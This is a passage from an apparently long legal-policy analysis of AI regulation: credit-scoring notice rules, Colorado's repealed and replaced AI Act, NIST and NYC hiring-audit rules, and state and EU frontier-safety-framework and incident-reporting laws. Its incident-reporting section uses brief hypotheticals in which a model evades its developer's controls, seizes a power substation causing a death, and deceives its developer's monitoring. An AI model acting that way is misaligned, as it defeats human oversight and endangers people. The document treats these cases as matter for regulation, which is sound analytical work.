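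The exclusion may not last. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. A separate OCC framework (2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, and has a section on extending model risk management. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

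A bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and still send misleading notices. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can misreport the reasons for a model's predictions even when the model predicts defaults well. The OCC has also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance as well as financial soundness.

### The same model at three lenders

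Suppose a software company sells one scoring model to two national banks and an online lender that is not a bank.

| | Bank with $40 billion | Bank with $5 billion | Online lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusing credit | Required | Required | Required |
| Main federal enforcer of that duty | CFPB | OCC | CFPB or Federal Trade Commission |
| SR 26-2 | Relevant, not binding | Relevant only if its models or activities create unusual risk | Does not apply |

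Federal bank supervisors would expect the larger bank to test the model itself or have someone else test it. They would not expect this of the online lender if it bought the model, but the lender would have to give refused applicants the same reasons as the bank. State law can add duties, and state authorities can enforce some of the federal ones.

Regulation B treats age as a special case. A lender may use age to predict repayment only if its scoring system is statistically sound and does not count old age against people. The system must keep meeting "recognized professional statistical standards", a dynamic reference to texts that the regulation does not name and the lender has to find. This requirement applies to all three lenders, including the one outside SR 26-2.

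If the three lenders receive applications through one website, the website can send a single refusal notice for all of them. If that notice gives reasons, it must make clear which reasons each lender relied on. A lender is not liable for the website's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent errors.

### Credit scoring in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. From 2 December 2027, the provider of the model will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, but it can assess its own compliance without a notified body.

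| | United States | EU, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the main duties arise | When a lender decides on credit | Before the system goes on the market or into use |
| Loans to companies | Covered, with some different notice rules | Scoring of companies is not on the list |
| Training data | No general rule in Regulation B | Article 10 |
| Explanation to the applicant | Principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
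| Effects on groups of people | Effects test removed from Regulation B | The lender must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use |

Under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, a bank that develops its own scoring model can meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. A software company that sells the same model can't, and would look to EN 18286 instead. The bank must still follow the Act's own rules on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

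An American lender that expanded into Germany with only its US paperwork would probably have too little documentation on its training data and on fundamental rights. A German lender that expanded into the United States might have a thorough technical file and still break US law the first time it refused an applicant, if it gave no explanation and didn't tell the applicant of the right to request one.

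## Colorado's repealed AI Act and the NIST framework

Regulation B covers only credit. In May 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on AI in important decisions about people, including those on loans, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. The law cited a voluntary framework as a reference for judging whether a company had managed its risks well enough. The framework came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate AI. Two years later Colorado replaced the law with one that does not mention NIST.

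### The presumption and the defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. The EU defines the term differently. Developers and deployers of these systems in Colorado had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

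If the attorney general sued, a deployer had "a rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care if it had complied with the Act's section on deployers and any rules the attorney general had made. That section required notices to consumers, an impact assessment of each system at least once a year, and a risk management program. Only the program requirement referred to NIST. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. It also had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

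Following the NIST framework did not by itself create the presumption of reasonable care. A deployer that followed the framework well but completed no impact assessments would not have qualified. Developers had no duty to run a risk management program, and their presumption depended mainly on the documentation they gave to customers and the public.

The defense was for companies that had already broken the Act. A company could escape liability if it discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and was "otherwise in compliance with" a risk framework. For this defense, the Act named NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, while its rule on programs used "or". Read literally, a company had to comply with both, unless it relied on another recognised framework or one the attorney general had designated. The company bore the burden of proof.

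Both protections applied only in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. If a rejected tenant had sued under an ordinary discrimination law, the court would not have presumed that the landlord had been careful.

### Why the framework makes a poor legal test

NIST published the framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size and sector. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, privacy and fairness, and sets out four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *Map* covers the system's context and the people it could harm, *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers decisions about what to do with the results. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome. For Measure 2.11, for example, the outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

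Suppose a property manager's screening model approves 60% of white applicants for a flat and 45% of Black applicants. The company measures and records the gap, decides that differences in income explain it, and keeps using the model. It has done what Measure 2.11 describes. Whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable depends on how much risk the organisation will accept and the law allows, and NIST deliberately left that open. NIST also cautioned that the framework's actions are not a checklist, so an organisation can omit some and still use the framework as intended.

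That flexibility makes sense in a management guide for both hospitals and banks. How much trouble it causes in a statute depends on the wording. A court can decide whether a program is "reasonable considering" NIST's guidance, because courts routinely judge reasonableness and the framework is one factor among several. "In compliance with" requires a yes-or-no answer, and the framework doesn't define a passing standard. If the property manager cited its careful records and the attorney general cited a subcategory the manager had skipped, both would have a plausible argument. ISO/IEC 42001 at least contains requirements that an auditor can check, which may be why the legislature paired it with the framework, but it doesn't set a limit for the gap either.

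The reference was also dynamic, since it followed the "latest version" of the framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A federal government that opposed Colorado's law on discrimination could therefore have changed one of the texts it relied on, without Colorado having any say. The law also allowed the use of other frameworks, which would have reduced the effect.

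### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers first postponed it, moving the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

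Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court on 9 April 2026. xAI argued that the Act violated free speech and was too vague. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes its complaint that the Act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" or "historical discrimination". The Act defined the first two terms at some length. It did not define "historical discrimination", even though it exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress such discrimination.

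The federal government joined the case on 24 April, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that day. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Two days earlier, the CFPB had published its rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, so both agencies were opposing disparate-impact standards, one in court and the other through rulemaking. Colorado could have replied that its definition covered only "unlawful" impact, though a duty to guard against foreseeable risks goes further than a ban.

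The court never ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. On 14 May, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repeals the 2024 Act and replaces it with a narrower law.

SB 26-189, including its repeal of the old Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not cancel the old Act's start date of 30 June 2026. As written, the law has therefore imposed the 2024 duties since 30 June and will do so until the end of December, although the attorney general has agreed not to enforce them. Someone who read in May that Colorado had repealed its AI Act could easily have concluded, wrongly, that no duties applied for the rest of the year.

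The court's order also protects companies against enforcement of the new law. The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file. The order requires xAI to file it within 28 days of "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* counted the 28 days from the new law, which gave a deadline of 11 June. The words could equally mean 28 days from the final rules under the new law. If they do, and if Colorado adopts those rules in late December, companies' duties will begin on 1 January but will be unenforceable for weeks or months, because only the attorney general may enforce them.

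Most of what the Justice Department argued against is gone, since the new law contains neither a duty to prevent disparate impact nor an exemption for diversity. xAI may still object to the disclosures the new law requires.

### What a company with a NIST program needs now

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Suppose the property manager has 80 employees, bought its screening model from a software company, and built its compliance program around the NIST framework in 2025.

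| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 | The property manager from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management program | Required | Not required | May drop it |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Not required | May drop it, unless another law requires one |
| Notice before a decision | Given to each consumer, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough | Can simplify its notice |
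| Notice after a refusal | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data and sources | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role, how to get details, and the applicant's rights | Needs a new letter and a way to meet the deadline |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | By a trained person who can override the decision, if commercially reasonable | Has to train reviewers and give them the evidence |
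| Records | Impact assessments, until three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision | Should log which version of the model scored each applicant |
| Discrimination it discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report | Can stop reporting |
| After a violation | Defense for those who fix it and follow a framework | Usually 60 days to fix it after a warning | Gets no credit for following NIST |

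If the company kept working from its 2025 list, it would do several things the law no longer requires and fail to send the 30-day letter. Much of its earlier work is still useful. It already knows where its data come from and what the model's developer has documented, and it will need that information to answer applicants' questions.

Companies also have a reason to keep testing for bias. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* points out that the new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift a party's own liability to the other. A company that can show careful testing should be in a better position when a court divides liability. But the testing is only evidence and creates no presumption in the company's favor, and complying with SB 26-189 is not a defense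 under any other law.

Law firms disagree about whether the new law covers more systems or fewer. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its scope significantly narrower. Goodwin thinks the threshold may be lower, because an output now has to be only a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision. But the output must also affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 Act it only had to be capable of altering it. That requirement looks slightly harder to meet, although the new law also covers simpler software not usually called AI.

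The new law also changes the exemptions. The 2024 Act treated a bank as compliant if its supervisors imposed equivalent requirements, including regular audits for discrimination. The non-binding SR 26-2 would hardly have met that condition, and the new law drops the exemption. A lender can use its federal refusal notice in Colorado only if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The online lender with the pawn shop model would therefore have to add that it used an automated system and explain how to get more information. The CT software is almost entirely outside the law because Colorado exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees.

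### References in the new rules

SB 26-189 requires only that a refusal notice describe the decision and the system's role. It leaves the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft dated 11 August, would require companies to give specific principal reasons for a refusal, much as Regulation B does, and to name each source of the applicant's data.

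Colorado's draft rules still refer to outside texts. For online notices, they incorporate version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, dated 12 December 2024, and exclude "any later amendments". For a separate law on chatbots, they incorporate an ISO standard on checking users' ages. Both references are to dated editions, whereas the 2024 Act referred to the "latest version". The accessibility guidelines are free to read online, but the draft includes no promise of free online access to the ISO standard.

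*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a second draft of the rules, dated 6 October. That draft would presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had looked at its output and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption. The complaint is fair, but the company could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial information independently.

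The Chamber also wants 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage. Companies have a good argument about timing at least, since they may have only days to read the final text before it takes effect.

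### Texas and the generative AI profile

The property manager may still want its NIST program if it also operates in Texas, whose Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas law bans certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but it imposes no general duty of care. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove discriminatory intent.

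The Texas law mentions NIST only in a defense. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The word "substantially" makes this more lenient than Colorado's wording, and Texas does not also require ISO/IEC 42001. But the profile, a 2024 supplement to NIST's main framework, covers systems that generate text, images and similar content, which a tenant-scoring model does not do. The property manager would therefore do better to rely on the main framework as another recognised framework.

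The defense fits oddly with a ban on intentional discrimination, since a company that set out to discriminate is unlikely to discover this in an internal review. It makes more sense when managers at a large company find out that one team has been discriminating. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a company could break the law through carelessness, so rewarding companies for looking for problems could uncover more violations.

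Such defenses can encourage companies to manage risks without forcing the same procedures on everyone, and can spare legislators from writing a technical manual. But companies may produce records mainly to show a court, and a guide written to help people think through risks may become harder to improve once lawsuits depend on its wording.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City tried writing the test into the rules. The city has enforced its Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated tools employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

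The city's rules define the calculation, so the employer needs no outside standard to work it out. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%), the *impact ratio* for women is 0.75. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer complies whether it publishes 0.75 or 0.4. The NIST framework also leaves open how much bias is too much.

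Compliance has been hard to check. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for information that a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools are exempt. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test and do not have to publish their decision. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

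A later audit suggests that some companies were ignoring the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department that enforces it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

So a self-contained rule did not do noticeably better, though the reasons have little to do with references to other texts. Employers could decide for themselves that the law did not apply, and the city rarely checked. Colorado's new law could develop the same weakness, because a company that believes a human made the real decision will send no notice, and the applicant will not know to complain. That is the best argument for the presumption that the Chamber wants Colorado to remove, which would require a company to have evidence of independent human review,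 not just its own assertion.

### The federal push against state laws

The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was part of a wider campaign. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name. The law firm Proskauer believes the Colorado case was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law after the order. In March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework for Congress.

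An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected Colorado's law to take effect on 1 January, along with new California rules on the same subject.

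Those two sets of rules show why companies want a single national law. Suppose a recruiter uses software that ranks job applicants, but reads the applications too and can ignore the ranking. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects who gets the job. California's rules do not apply, because they cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter who understands the ranking, weighs it with other information and has the power to decide counts as human involvement. California also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado has no size threshold. Colorado's law covers insurance decisions, which California's rules leave out. An employer in both states has to analyze the same product twice, and the cost falls hardest on firms without a legal department.

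Supporters of state laws answer that there is no federal law to take their place. If Congress overrode them without creating new duties, the property manager would face the same rules nationwide, but almost none would cover AI in housing decisions. Older laws against discrimination would remain, but a rejected applicant would often lack the information to use them. States can also correct their mistakes fairly quickly. Colorado rewrote its law before anyone had enforced it, partly because businesses and the governor had shown that it was too complicated.

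The argument for uniformity is strongest for definitions and the form of notices, where differences between states cost money and protect hardly anyone. It is weaker for the level of protection, on which states disagree for political reasons. Congress could set common definitions and a minimum set of rights, and let states add further rights. In its lawsuit against Colorado, the administration went further by asking a court to strike down the state's protections without replacing them.

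## Laws that rely on AI developers' own safety frameworks

Colorado's 2024 Act measured a company's program partly against a NIST framework. For the most capable AI models, California, New York, Illinois and the EU rely instead on a document the developer writes itself. This document, a *frontier safety framework*, describes how the developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before any law required one.

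### Which developers need a framework

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a *large frontier developer*, one with annual revenue above $500 million, needs a framework. The framework must address *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

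The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

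The Code also covers more kinds of risk than the state laws. Developers that sign it must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", such as someone using a model to help distort the beliefs of a whole population. The state laws have no equivalent requirement, so a framework written only for California would probably leave out this risk.

### What the laws say about standards and best practice

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail"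 how it "handles" the same subjects, so a two-sentence answer that was enough in California might not be enough in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks required by the two states identical, which is true of the subjects but not of the detail required.

None of the three laws names a standard. A developer could write that it finds no existing standard suitable, since that also describes an approach. The reference to standards is therefore weaker than a requirement to "take into account" standards. But each law requires the developer to "comply with" its own framework, so whatever the developer writes is binding until the developer changes it.

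The Code sets a higher minimum by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework. Its glossary defines *best practice* as whatever the providers of such models accept as best at a given time, and the *state of the art* as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Both terms are dynamic references to texts that nobody publishes in numbered editions. If the leading developers all dropped a test, it might no longer be best practice. Developers would find it harder to lower the state of the art because it includes outside research, but a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about what counts as the forefront.

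Each state law also allows a state body to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer may follow instead of the state's own rules. In California and New York, the federal text can replace only the incident reporting rules. In Illinois it can replace the whole Act, provided that it also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal text but fails to follow it breaks state law, even if the text is guidance that binds nobody else. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would give similar credit to developers that agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

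### Breaking or weakening a framework

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who checks the framework | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | A new office oversees the law; the attorney general can sue | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | The EU's AI Office, which receives an unredacted copy |
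| If the developer changes it | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Record the reasons and give the AI Office access within five business days |
| If the developer breaks it | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | No penalty under the Code, but possible fines under the AI Act |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the Illinois law starts in 2027 and the audits in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. Incident reporting is not delayed until 2028.

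Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose company A promises ten safety tests before each release and runs nine, while company B promises "appropriate testing" and runs two. Company A has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million. Company B probably hasn't broken its framework, although it ran far fewer tests. The bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk help only if company B claims to have done more than it did.

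A developer can also remove a commitment from its framework before acting against it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a version that dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. SB 53 was already in force, but when a framework changes, it requires only that the developer publish the new text and explain the reasons. It doesn't set a minimum level of protection or require anyone to approve the change.

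Under the Code, a weakened framework must still be state of the art. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model and record any cases in which they did not follow them. Signing the Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A developer that breaks the Act's own rules for these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

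### Three frameworks on biological weapons

The states let each developer decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The table compares what three developers had written about biological weapons in their safety frameworks by the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. All three developers revise these frameworks often.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
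|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Meaningful help for novices to create known biological threats | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Required safeguards | A set level of protection against misuse and theft of the model | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Security controls, and a documented argument that release is safe |
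| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

None of these thresholds includes a number. If a test showed that a model helps biology graduates make a known toxin that could kill a few people, the model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on severe harm. SB 53 allows both thresholds. The Code requires risk tiers to be "measurable" and to include a safety margin, so "significant" help would need a more precise definition. All three companies made the final decision internally.

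SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a brief framework could score badly. They also depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria. Still, the wide range is good evidence that the frameworks' content is uneven.

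Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) used a similar method to rate SB 53 itself on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment.

Comparing frameworks is also difficult because developers use the same words differently. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's. They propose common templates for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each template links a claim, such as "the model cannot help a novice make a toxin", to evidence and the reasoning that connects the two. This would make it easier to see where two developers disagree, though someone would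 still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### One incident and four sets of deadlines

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and offers one frontier model in the EU and all three states. In March 2027, an electricity company in Germany is using the model to maintain its software. The model evades its developer's controls, takes over a substation and damages equipment beyond repair. A patient at home dies when their ventilator loses power. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's engineers find logs that give them good reason to believe their model was responsible. They confirm it on Friday.

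| Regime | What makes it reportable | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days: Wednesday 3 March | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | A death | Same | 10 days: 11 March | Same |
| New York | Loss of control causing death | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
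| Illinois | Same | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours: 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| California | Same | Discovery of the incident | 15 days: 16 March | Office of Emergency Services |

None of the state definitions requires the harm to occur in that state, so the developer must report a death in Germany to all three. If the model still threatens another substation, the state laws also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

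Suppose the developer's safety team built its procedure around California's 15-day deadline and sends one report to everyone on 16 March. The report is on time in California, 12 days late in New York and Illinois, and 13 days late under the EU's Code. If the team had assumed 72 hours everywhere, the report would still have been a day late under the Code.

The starting points are less clear than the deadlines. In California, the team could argue that it "discovered" the incident when it confirmed the cause on Friday, which would move the deadline to 20 March. New York's law gives two starting points without stating which applies when they differ. Using the earlier one is safer, especially given the law's history. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, and legislators negotiated the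 stricter rule. Illinois avoids the problem by making reasonable belief the only starting point.

A team could aim to report everything within two days, but the definitions differ too.

| Invented incident | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), but nobody gets hurt | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days as a serious cybersecurity breach |
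| Outside any test, the model deceives its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| The model's medical advice makes one user seriously ill | Not reportable | Reportable within 15 days |

A team that used California's definition for everything would miss the first and third incidents. The first may not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, however, because the Act's own definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

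SB 53 contains two definitions of "critical safety incident". For reporting, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In the whistleblower section, theft that leads only to property damage also counts. Someone who used the whistleblower definition for reporting could report incidents that the law does not require them to report.

The states' incident reports need little more than the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. The Code's first report must also cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. If the team sent the AI Office a copy of its New York report, the copy would be incomplete even if it arrived within two days.

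Reporting duties also depend on the developer's legal status. A developer that has not signed the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. Under the state laws, frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system built on the model may also have to report under Article 73 of the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) treats this duty as separate from the model developer's.

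Law firms disagree about how similar the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and cites its 72-hour deadline for incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the frameworks fairly well, but a team that relied on it when reporting incidents could miss New York's deadline.

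### The EU's checklist for Commitment 8

A fixed list can work well for interpreting one known text. Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility for managing systemic risk within a company. Measure 8.1 requires the developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. Measure 8.2 requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for those jobs, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". The state laws cover all of this in one item on internal governance practices.

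The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the risk management works. This resembles the presumption of conformity in EU product law, but it covers only one measure of a voluntary code.

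The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) turns Measure 8.1 into a detailed checklist. The report interprets the measure's wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practices in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for all three measures but offers a checklist only for 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification.

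A checklist seems suited to questions such as whether the head of research is also the chief risk officer. The answer is yes or no, an outsider can check it, and if it is yes, the company knows what to fix. A checklist would be less useful for risk culture. One of the Code's signs of a healthy culture is that staff use the internal reporting channels. A company that had to tick a box for this could encourage trivial reports while employees still feared raising serious concerns.

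A company could pass a good checklist for Measure 8.1 and still fail Measure 8.2, for example if its chief risk officer had no staff. The Code also lets small companies use simpler arrangements, and any developer may assign the responsibilities in another way that suits its structure. An unticked box is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't settle whether the company has complied. The report's recommendations are not part of the Code and could become outdated if the Code changes.

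### Whether developers should write their own rules

Developers know things about their models that legislators do not, including how unreleased versions perform in tests. They can also change a framework within days of discovering a new danger, much faster than standards bodies have produced standards for the AI Act. If a law specified today's test for whether a model can help with biological weapons, new models could soon all pass or all fail it, and regulators would learn very little from the results.

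The main objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that earns money from releasing a model also sets the danger threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The legislatures partly recognised this problem. In the findings of both SB 53 and RAISE, they credit the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but add that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Yet both laws respond mainly by requiring publication, which helps only if outsiders can tell a strong framework from a weak one.

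It would be better if developers chose the test methods and a public body set minimum levels of protection. The Code partly moves towards this by requiring measurable tiers, access for external evaluators and a report to the AI Office before release. The developer still chooses the tiers but has to justify them to someone outside the company.

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. MultiState reports that audit requirements were dropped from the California and New York laws. The auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Skadden's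 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

These audits should make it harder for a company to promise ten tests and quietly run nine, but they will do less about a company that promises very little. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, which requires the developer to describe its approach and follow it but sets no minimum level of safety. Company B, which promises "appropriate testing", could therefore get a good report. The auditor might still point out that this promise is too vague to check, and readers could compare the report with those on other developers.

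Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none, so they too will have to interpret what the law refers to. Auditing frontier safety is too new to have a settled method, and the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the law's signing to develop one. Auditors may find little to examine under Illinois law early in 2028, because the framework and audit duties start on the same day. But developers that have followed SB 53 since 2026 should already have two years of records to show them.

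## Company usage policies and contracts that defer to applicable law

Developers write frontier safety frameworks that bind themselves and *usage policies* that bind their customers. A customer accepts the usage policy as part of its contract and can lose access to the model for breaking the policy, even without breaking the law.

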